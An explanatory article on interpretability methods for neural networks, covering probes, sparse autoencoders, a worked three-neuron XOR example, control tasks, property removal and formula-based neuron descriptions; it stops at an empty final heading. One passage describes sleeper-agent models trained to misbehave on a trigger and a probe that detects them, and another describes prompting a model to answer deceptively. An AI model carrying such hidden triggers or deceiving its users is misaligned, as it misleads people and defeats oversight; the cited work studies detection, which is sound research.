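# Methods for explaining how neurons compute together: probes, circuits and rules

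## What it means for neurons to compute together

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small, similar calculations called neurons. Engineers decide how many neurons to use and which ones connect, but a training procedure sets the strength of each connection, adjusting it over many examples until the outputs are right. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, signals pass from layer to layer without loops. Such a network can work very well even when nobody knows how it gets its answers. Looking at its neurons one at a time often doesn't help much, because most answers depend on many of them at once.

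Researchers have three main ways to explain what a group of neurons does. A probe is a small classifier used to test whether the neurons' outputs carry enough information to predict a chosen property of the input. A circuit is a small set of neurons, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. A rule states which neurons are active together, or which answer a pattern of activity implies. For example, the algorithm in *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a whole trained network into a list of decision rules.

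These approaches have different origins. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 among people who studied language and wanted to know whether a layer's activity carried grammatical information. The circuits programme grew out of work on image recognition in 2020. Attempts to turn a trained network into something like a set of formal rules go back at least to 1992, when researchers extracted finite automata (simple machines that step between a fixed number of states) from networks with loops. Much of this work is now called mechanistic interpretability.

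### From one neuron to a block of them

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function f:

a = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, its total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. A very common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Here it would give an activation of 0.87. With a bias of −0.5, the total would have been −0.13 and the activation would have been 0.

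A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs, each with its own weights and bias. If each row of a matrix W holds one neuron's weights, the layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the vector of inputs, b is the vector of biases, and f is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The next layer takes h as its input. Without f, ten layers could compute nothing that one layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

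Convolutional networks, which mostly handle images, apply the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the image. This neuron, called a filter, takes in only a small patch at a time, say three pixels by three, and produces a grid of activations that are high wherever its pattern occurs. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus inspected the filters of the image classifier AlexNet and found edge detectors in the early layers and filters for more complex patterns in later layers.

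The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector twice. Attention adds information from other tokens; then the MLP block, a small feedforward network, works on each token's vector r by itself:

MLP(r) = W2·f(W1·r + b1) + b2

W1 usually turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers, f acts on each number, and W2 brings the list back to the original length. The block's neurons are the entries of the long list after f and before W2. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers as neuron activations. Many recent models have a gated version of the block, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through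 a nonlinear function.

We stop before W2 because f acts on each entry of the long list separately, which makes those entries special. The residual stream has no such special entries. One could rotate the whole vector and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically with completely different coordinates. A space with special coordinates is said to have a privileged basis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for the coordinates of such a space. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron means, though the answer may not be simple.

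### Why single neurons may not be enough

Some neurons stand for one thing, especially in image models, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls polysemanticity widespread in large language models, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points to similar findings in brains.

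The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. On this hypothesis, each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap. If there are more directions than neurons, most neurons have to help represent several features.

A small example shows how features in superposition can still be told apart. Suppose five features share two dimensions, with their directions spaced 72° apart around a circle. If one feature is on at strength 1, the activity along its own direction is 1. The activity is 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU with a bias of about −0.31 removes all four false readings and keeps a weakened version of the true one. But if two features that are not neighbours are on, the inactive feature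 between them reads 0.62 and the two active ones read only 0.19 each, so the ReLU keeps only the inactive feature. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually off and two are rarely on together.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it, varying how often each feature was on. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, the networks packed in more of them in overlapping directions, which a version without the ReLU never did.

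This is good evidence that superposition can happen. It may not explain the polysemantic neurons in large language models, though, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though no feature directions overlap.

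One response to polysemantic neurons is to change the unit of analysis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a few active features from a large learned set. It takes a vector of recorded activations a and computes a strength for each feature, c = ReLU(We·(a − bd) + be). It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions:

a ≈ bd + c1·d1 + c2·d2 + …

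Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty λ·(c1 + c2 + …). Every active feature adds to the penalty, so the SAE learns to use only a few at a time. In their main analysis, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on 8 billion recorded vectors to split the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Many of the features were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

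The rebuilt activations are only approximate, though, and the errors can make the model much worse at predicting text. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, with a 16-million-feature SAE inserted, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE also describes activations without explaining how the weights produce them. Neurons may not be the worse unit, either, since Arora and colleagues find circuits of plain neurons as sparse as circuits of SAE features.

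### A network small enough to work by hand

None of these complications is needed to see neurons computing together. Take a network with three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each of them 0 or 1, with all eight combinations equally likely. It has three hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3)

The output is a weighted sum, y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3. The network classifies the input as "exactly one" (exactly one of x1 and x2 is on) when y is above 0, and as "not exactly one" otherwise.

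| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not exactly one |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | not exactly one |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | exactly one |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | exactly one |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | exactly one |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | exactly one |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not exactly one |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | not exactly one |

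The answer is right every time. The function is the logical operation "exclusive or" (XOR). Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the kind then in use cannot compute it. Jurafsky and Martin print a solution with the same h1, h2 and output weights, following a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. The extra input x3 and neuron h3 contribute nothing to the answer.

h2 can't do the job alone. It is 0 both when neither input is on and when exactly one is, but those two situations need different answers. The best possible guess from h2, which is to say "exactly one" whenever it is 0, is right in six cases out of eight.

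The value of h1 is 0, 1 or 2, and the network has to pick out the cases where it is 1. The output compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, and no single cut-off on h1 separates 1 from both 0 and 2, so a cut-off on h1 again gets at most six of the eight cases right. The network needs h2 to reduce the value 2 to 0. An outside observer who could check whether h1 equals 1 would get all eight cases right, so h1 does contain the answer, but in a form the output can't extract without h2.

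### What an explanation can claim

Whether the answer is "in" h1 depends on what one means by "in", and much confusion about neural networks comes from mixing up different meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes principles for distinguishing them, drawing on neuroscience, where the same confusions arose earlier. The paper starts from the idea that every inference depends on how one measures. In h1, for example, a cut-off finds six right answers and a test for equality finds eight.

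The weakest claims describe only a regularity in activity. In the example network, the table shows that h1 is active whenever h2 is. This would still be true if every output weight were 0, so it isn't evidence about how the network reaches its answer.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. The value of h3 always equals x3, so anyone who can see h3 can recover x3 perfectly, and x3 is said to be decodable from h3. But h3 has an output weight of 0, so the network makes no use of it. Hu and colleagues stress this distinction between information that is present and information that later computation uses. They cite work on human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. To show that a network uses information, one has to remove or change the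 information and see whether anything downstream changes. Changing h3 has no effect downstream, but holding h2 at 0 when x1 and x2 are both on raises y from 0 to 2, which flips the answer.

That establishes that h2 matters, but not what it does. It might signal that both inputs are on, or it might measure how far their sum exceeds one. These descriptions agree on all eight permitted inputs, so distinguishing them requires an input from outside the table. When x1 is 2 and x2 is 0, h2 is 1 although only one input is on, so "excess over one" is the better description of its role. Hu and colleagues ask for this kind of test, in which researchers state the operation a component is supposed to perform and then find a case where rival accounts lead to different predictions. They also warn that the effect of an intervention depends on the rest of the system as well as on its target. For example,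 after researchers disable some attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate for the loss.

Even if we know every neuron's role, we may not know how the roles fit together. h2 might suppress h1, or the two might act separately and combine only at the output. If we hold h2 at 0 again while both inputs are on, h1 stays at 2, so h2 does not act on h1 and the subtraction happens at the output. Hu and colleagues describe a similar question in mice planning a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor area in one half of the brain, the planning activity there soon recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced both halves. This suggested that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which a list of what each half does would not have shown.

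Two further principles concern the unit of explanation. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis that the evidence may overturn, and they recommend asking what stays the same when the conditions or the implementation change. For example, if we replace the first two hidden neurons with ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) and let the output add them, the new network gives the same answer on all eight inputs. But neither new neuron measures an excess over one, and the two are never active together. The description of h2 above therefore applies to one network that computes "exactly one", and a differently trained network might compute it another way.

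## Training a probe and judging what it found

A probe is quick to train and works on any network, so it is often the first method researchers try. Judging the result is harder, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with how the network works.

### The procedure

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's neurons distinguish French text from other text. We collect passages in French and in other languages and label each one 1 or 0. We run the model on every passage and record the activations of one layer, which gives a vector h for each passage. Then we fit a linear classifier to these vectors, usually by logistic regression:

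p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight per neuron, b is a bias, and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average error, usually with a small penalty on large weights. The error is −ln p for a French passage and −ln(1 − p) for any other. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe classifies a passage as French when w·h + b is above 0, so its boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, perpendicular to w.

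A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its score on held-out examples counts. Examples from the same document should all go in the same set, either training or held-out.

The score also needs a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to label the names of people, places and so on from the activations of the language model BERT. The probe was right for 93.5% of words, but giving every word the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Many studies therefore report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1, however common each label is.

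What a good score means depends on the negative examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. A probe that only detects people will do well if the negative examples are random words. But if every example is a person's name, the probe can't distinguish information about politicians from information about politics in general.

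### Choosing the layer and the kind of probe

Layers carry different information, so researchers usually train a separate probe at each one. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers and not only the peak. With a language model, researchers must also choose which token's activations to use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) record activations at the last token, where attention can have brought in information from the whole text. Gurnee and colleagues instead average over all the tokens of a passage when they probe for its language. The average is less specific, since a neuron that responds only to French nouns would also have a higher average on French passages.

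Most researchers start with a linear probe. Each neuron in the next layer begins with a weighted sum of its inputs, so it could in principle extract whatever a linear probe on those inputs can. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) builds on this idea to prove that if a transformer extracts a feature through a linear map, such as the one that produces its output scores, the feature must occupy the same directions of activation space in every context. The theorem covers only features that a linear map can extract, and it doesn't guarantee that any given property is one of them.

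In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output with a small nonlinear network. In some training runs, the model got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. The activations contained the information the model needed to answer, but the linear probe could not reliably extract it. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

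A nonlinear probe, typically a small MLP, would detect information of this kind, but it may compute the property itself from features that the network never combined. The more powerful the probe, the less we can learn about the network from its success.

### Limiting the number of neurons

An ordinary probe may spread its weights over thousands of neurons, so it can show that a layer contains some information but not which neurons hold it. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues addressed this with k-sparse probing, which limits the probe to at most k neurons. They probed the MLP blocks of seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties, including the language of a passage, parts of speech and facts about people.

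Their procedure starts with the labelled activations of one layer. To save time, they discard most neurons, keeping those whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. They then choose k of the remaining neurons. For small k, they use an optimisation algorithm that can prove it has found the best subset. For larger k, they train a probe, keep only the neurons with the largest weights, train again on those, and repeat until k remain. Finally, they fit a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons and test it on held-out data.

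To score it, they use precision (the share of the probe's positive verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of true positives that it catches), which they combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall give different information about what a single neuron represents. A neuron with high recall and low precision may represent something broader than the property being probed for, or several unrelated things. One with high precision and low recall may represent something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French.

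With k = 1, the method found neurons that were active almost only in French text, or only in code written in Go. Holding one of the French neurons at zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average. In the largest model, the same test raised the error by only 0.2%, so a neuron can be an excellent indicator of French and still contribute little to the model's predictions on French text.

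For other properties, one neuron wasn't enough. Several neurons in an early layer responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three of them separated the phrase from nearly everything else, which is what superposition predicts. However, needing several neurons doesn't prove superposition. A model might represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. A 3-sparse probe would then do well and a 1-sparse probe badly, even though each neuron has a single clear meaning.

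High scores can also be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score. The method may also leave out neurons that matter but duplicate others, because it selects the smallest sufficient set.

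### Probing the example network

The three-neuron network from the previous section has only eight possible inputs, so we can work out the best possible score of any probe by counting cases.

| Property | Activations probed | Best linear probe | Best probe of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one | x1, x2, x3 (the inputs) | 75% | 100% |
| exactly one | h1 | 75% | 100% |
| exactly one | h2 | 75% | 75% |
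| exactly one | h1, h2, h3 | 100% | 100% |
| x3 | h1, h2, h3 | 100% | 100% |
| x1 | h1, h2, h3 | 75% | 75% |

The linear probe's accuracy rises from 75% on the inputs to 100% on the hidden layer because the hidden layer puts the answer into a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe can use the network's own output weights, since h1 − 2·h2 is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on and 0 otherwise. A nonlinear probe would not have revealed this change, because it can compute XOR by itself and so scores 100% on the raw inputs.

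Logistic regression trained on the inputs would not reach the 75% accuracy that the best linear boundary allows. When all eight inputs are equally common, its loss is smallest with every weight at 0, so it gives every input a probability of one half.

The network uses x1, but no probe can recover it reliably. When x1 and x2 are both off or both on, a probe can read x1 from the hidden layer. In the other four cases, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0 whichever of the two is on, so any probe must guess and will be right in half of them, which brings its total to six cases out of eight. A probe can decode x3 perfectly, as we saw earlier, even though the network doesn't use it.

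Sparse probing can also miss the best pair of neurons here. The average of h1 is 1 whether or not the answer is "exactly one", because its values of 0 and 2 balance out when it isn't. Ranking neurons by difference in averages therefore gives h1 a score of 0, the same as the useless h3, while h2 scores 0.5. A method that picked the two top-ranked neurons might choose h2 and h3 and stay at 75% accuracy. Only a search over pairs is sure to find h1 and h2, which together reach 100%. The initial filter that Gurnee and colleagues use could discard a neuron like h1 before the search begins.

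### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

Nobody can count cases in a large network, so researchers use controls. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They worried that a probe might recognise each word and memorise its usual tag. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

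A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, which its accuracy on the real tags alone wouldn't show. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and neurons during training, is the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity.

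Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward pure memorising in a way that real language doesn't. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. In its experiments, control accuracy dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained language model. Selectivity therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recover a word's identity from the activations.

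Another approach is to penalize complex probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it would take to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A property that requires a complicated probe or many examples therefore scores worse than one that a simple probe can learn from a few examples.

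The random labels also have to preserve the shortcut that the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by detecting the position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

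Researchers also probe untrained networks, because some information from the input gets through whatever the weights are. In the example network, any positive weight from x3 to h3 would make x3 perfectly decodable, so the 100% score isn't evidence of learning. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with untrained ones, and a linear probe still scored 96.3% on parts of speech, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Although the accuracies were close, selectivity was 20.6 points with the untrained layers and 31.4 with the trained one, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained case.

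### Removing the property

Neither random labels nor untrained networks show whether the network uses the information. For that, Elazar and colleagues remove the property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a linear probe has weights w, one can subtract the part of the activation vector that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w)·w

Now w·h′ is always 0, so the probe gives the same output for every input. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so the researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new linear probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the cleaned vectors.

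Removing anything from a vector may do damage, so they compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. In their first experiment, they removed directions from the vectors in BERT's last layer, which the model uses to predict the word at each position. Before any removal, the model predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
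|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech clearly matters to the model: removing it lowers accuracy by 32 points, while a random removal of the same size lowers it by less than 5. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing them does no harm. The result for grammatical relations is much less clear, because removing them takes out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and losing that many ruins the model whichever ones they are. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

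The result for phrase boundaries applies to the last layer and to words that BERT can see. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered the score by about one point. Removing them from the middle layers did more damage. Perhaps BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and only retains them in the last.

In the example network, we remove x3 by setting h3 to 0, and none of the eight answers changes. To remove "exactly one", we take out the direction (1, −2, 0). The hidden vector (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.4, 0), and y is now 0 on every input, so the network always answers "not exactly one". This shows that the network used that direction. But the hidden layer still contains the information, because h1 is now 0, 0.8 or 2, and a test for the middle value finds every "exactly one" case. A linear cut-off still gets six of the eight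 cases right, so the procedure would continue and remove the direction (2, 1, 0) as well. Then h1 and h2 are 0 on every input, and the hidden layer also loses the difference between neither input being on and both being on, which we never meant to remove.

Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes only linear information about a property and may also remove other properties correlated with it. To check for this unintended loss, they gave the model the true labels back and retrained its output layer. Performance recovered for part of speech but not fully for grammatical relations. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the model ignores the property, since a second copy elsewhere in the model may be enough to maintain the behaviour.

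### Where decoding and use come apart

Phrase boundaries in BERT are decodable but apparently unused at the last layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found within one network both information that was decodable but unused and information that was used but not decodable. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. The model treats each patch of the image as a token and gives its answer from an extra token, called CLS. To find out which tokens affected the answer, they copied a token's activations at one layer from the run on one image into the run on another.

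In one test, the first image contained shapes A and B and the second only A. Copying A's activations from the first run into the second, at a middle layer, changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although A was the same in both images. The token for A evidently contained information about the total, yet linear probes on such tokens recovered the count poorly in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, but copying the tokens no longer had any effect. The model doesn't use the patch tokens after the last layer, so they are then in the same position as h3. Probes on the CLS token exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only near the end.

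This pattern was found in one network, on 20 pairs of images. The evidence for "used but barely decodable" is also weaker than the evidence for "decodable but unused". Huang and Chang trained their probes on vectors of 768 numbers with only about 750 images, so the probes may have missed information that more data would have revealed. On the other hand, copying tokens between images with more shapes often moved the count only part of the way, which fits the probe result that the middle-layer tokens hold only a rough version of the total.

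A probe's weights can also be misleading even when the probe finds a direction that the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then split the model's activations into 16,384 SAE features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would have given fewer than one.

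They then removed features in sets of 16 and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| What was removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| the whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by direction and strength of activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The split is less sharp in these figures than the title implies. The probe's direction as a whole does affect behaviour, far more than random features do. But the features that line up best with the probe can't be assumed to be the cause, because a well-aligned feature may hardly ever be active. Taking activity into account nearly triples the effect. Removing the features high on both lists did not make the model honest. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.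 The study covers only one layer of one model.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether the direction a probe uses to detect a model's errors can also be used to correct them. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu classed a wrong answer as "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of its ten attempts. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. It identified only 34% of the overthinking errors. Its accuracy was 62.3% when both kinds of error were weighted equally, so the signal was real but modest.

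Liu then tried to correct the model by adding fixed directions to its residual stream as it generated text. None of 29 variants reliably improved its accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Erasing the overthinking direction did lower accuracy, by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. Liu suggests that the overthinking signal shares its direction with computations the model needs for correct answers, or that the direction is itself part of correct reasoning. Liu's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A small trained network that adjusted the activations nonlinearly raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the failure may be specific to fixed linear corrections.

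Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report a similar entanglement in two models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing the directions they tested there broadly damaged the models' abilities. Removing a single direction from the generation pathway mainly hurt spatial reasoning.

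### What probes are good for

A probe used only for detection doesn't have to find something the model itself uses. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector was the difference between two average activations, one from prompts in which the model says it is doing something dangerous and one from prompts in which it says it isn't. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although none of the prompts used to build it contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the deliberate training made the difference unusually easy to detect, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might be harder to catch.

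A probe was useful even on Liu's medical model, where it predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, against 0.569 for the best of five standard measures of uncertainty. Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Asking the model to state its own confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt made its answers worse.

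Training a probe also takes little computing power, since it only requires running the network once on each example and fitting a logistic regression to the results. More elaborate tools have not reliably outperformed ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared ordinary probes with probes on SAE features across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

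SAE features brought no meaningful average improvement when examples were scarce, when one label was rare or when some labels were wrong. They might have been expected to help most with such poor data, because each feature is supposed to stand for a meaningful concept. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, such as being in another language, plain logistic regression generalised better. SAE features helped the researchers spot mislabelled data and misleading patterns in it, but simple probes revealed much the same problems.

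## Writing a description or a formula for a single neuron

With a probe, we start from a property and look for it in the neurons, but for circuits and rules we need to start from a neuron and find what it responds to. Suppose an analysis finds that neuron 12 in one layer excites neuron 407 in the next, or that the two are usually active together. We learn very little about the network from this until we know what both neurons respond to. Researchers have described what a neuron responds to with a logical formula, a sentence in plain English or, for some units, a list of token patterns.

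### Formulas over labelled concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. To test a formula, they needed images whose pixels people had already labelled with concepts. The labels in their image collection covered 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

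The method first reduces each activation to on or off. For each filter, Mu and Andreas set a threshold that only 0.5% of all pixels exceed, and they count the filter as on at those pixels. They then score a formula by its intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (cases where the neuron is on and the formula is true) / (cases where at least one of these holds)

We can calculate the IoU for h1 in the example network by treating x1, x2 and x3 as the labelled concepts and counting h1 as on whenever it is above 0. It is on in six of the eight cases. x1 is true in four cases, all of them among those six, so its IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. x3 is also true in four cases, but h1 is on in only three of them. The union is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7 cases, so the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. The formula "x1 OR x2" is true in exactly the six cases where h1 is on, so its IoU is 1.

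With 1,105 concepts, there are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with AND, OR or AND NOT and one more concept, keeps the best ten of the results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. Stopping after the first step gives Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017.

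Longer formulas sometimes changed the interpretation completely. The best single label for one filter was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the filter really detected sports grounds. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 filters and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic.

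The scores were still low. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with ten, so even the better formulas missed most of what the filters responded to or covered much that they didn't. Some filters may respond to things that nobody labelled. One seemed to detect vertical rails, which weren't among the concepts, and the search returned the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

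### Strong and weak activations

A threshold at the top 0.5% also ignores most of a neuron's activity. If we count h1 as on only at its highest value, 2, the formula "x1 AND x2" gets a perfect IoU. But h1 is also 1 when just one of the two inputs is on, which is when the network answers "exactly one".

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) sorted each neuron's non-zero activations into several ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a separate formula for each range. Weak activations followed different formulas from strong ones. In preliminary experiments, the network's decisions also depended on several ranges, so the weak activations weren't just noise. They also warn that simply allowing longer formulas can inflate the score.

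In the example network, the right formula for the weaker range of h1 is "exactly one of x1 and x2", but a search that adds one concept at a time can never produce it. Ending a formula with "AND x1" makes it false whenever x1 is off. Ending it with "OR x1" makes it true whenever x1 is on, and ending it with "AND NOT x1" makes it false whenever x1 is on. "Exactly one" can be true or false whichever value x1 has, and the same goes for x2 and x3. The best formula such a search can find is "x1 OR x2", with an IoU of 0.67. A low score may therefore mean that the search can't produce a formula for what the neuron does, even if that is simple.

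### Descriptions written by a language model

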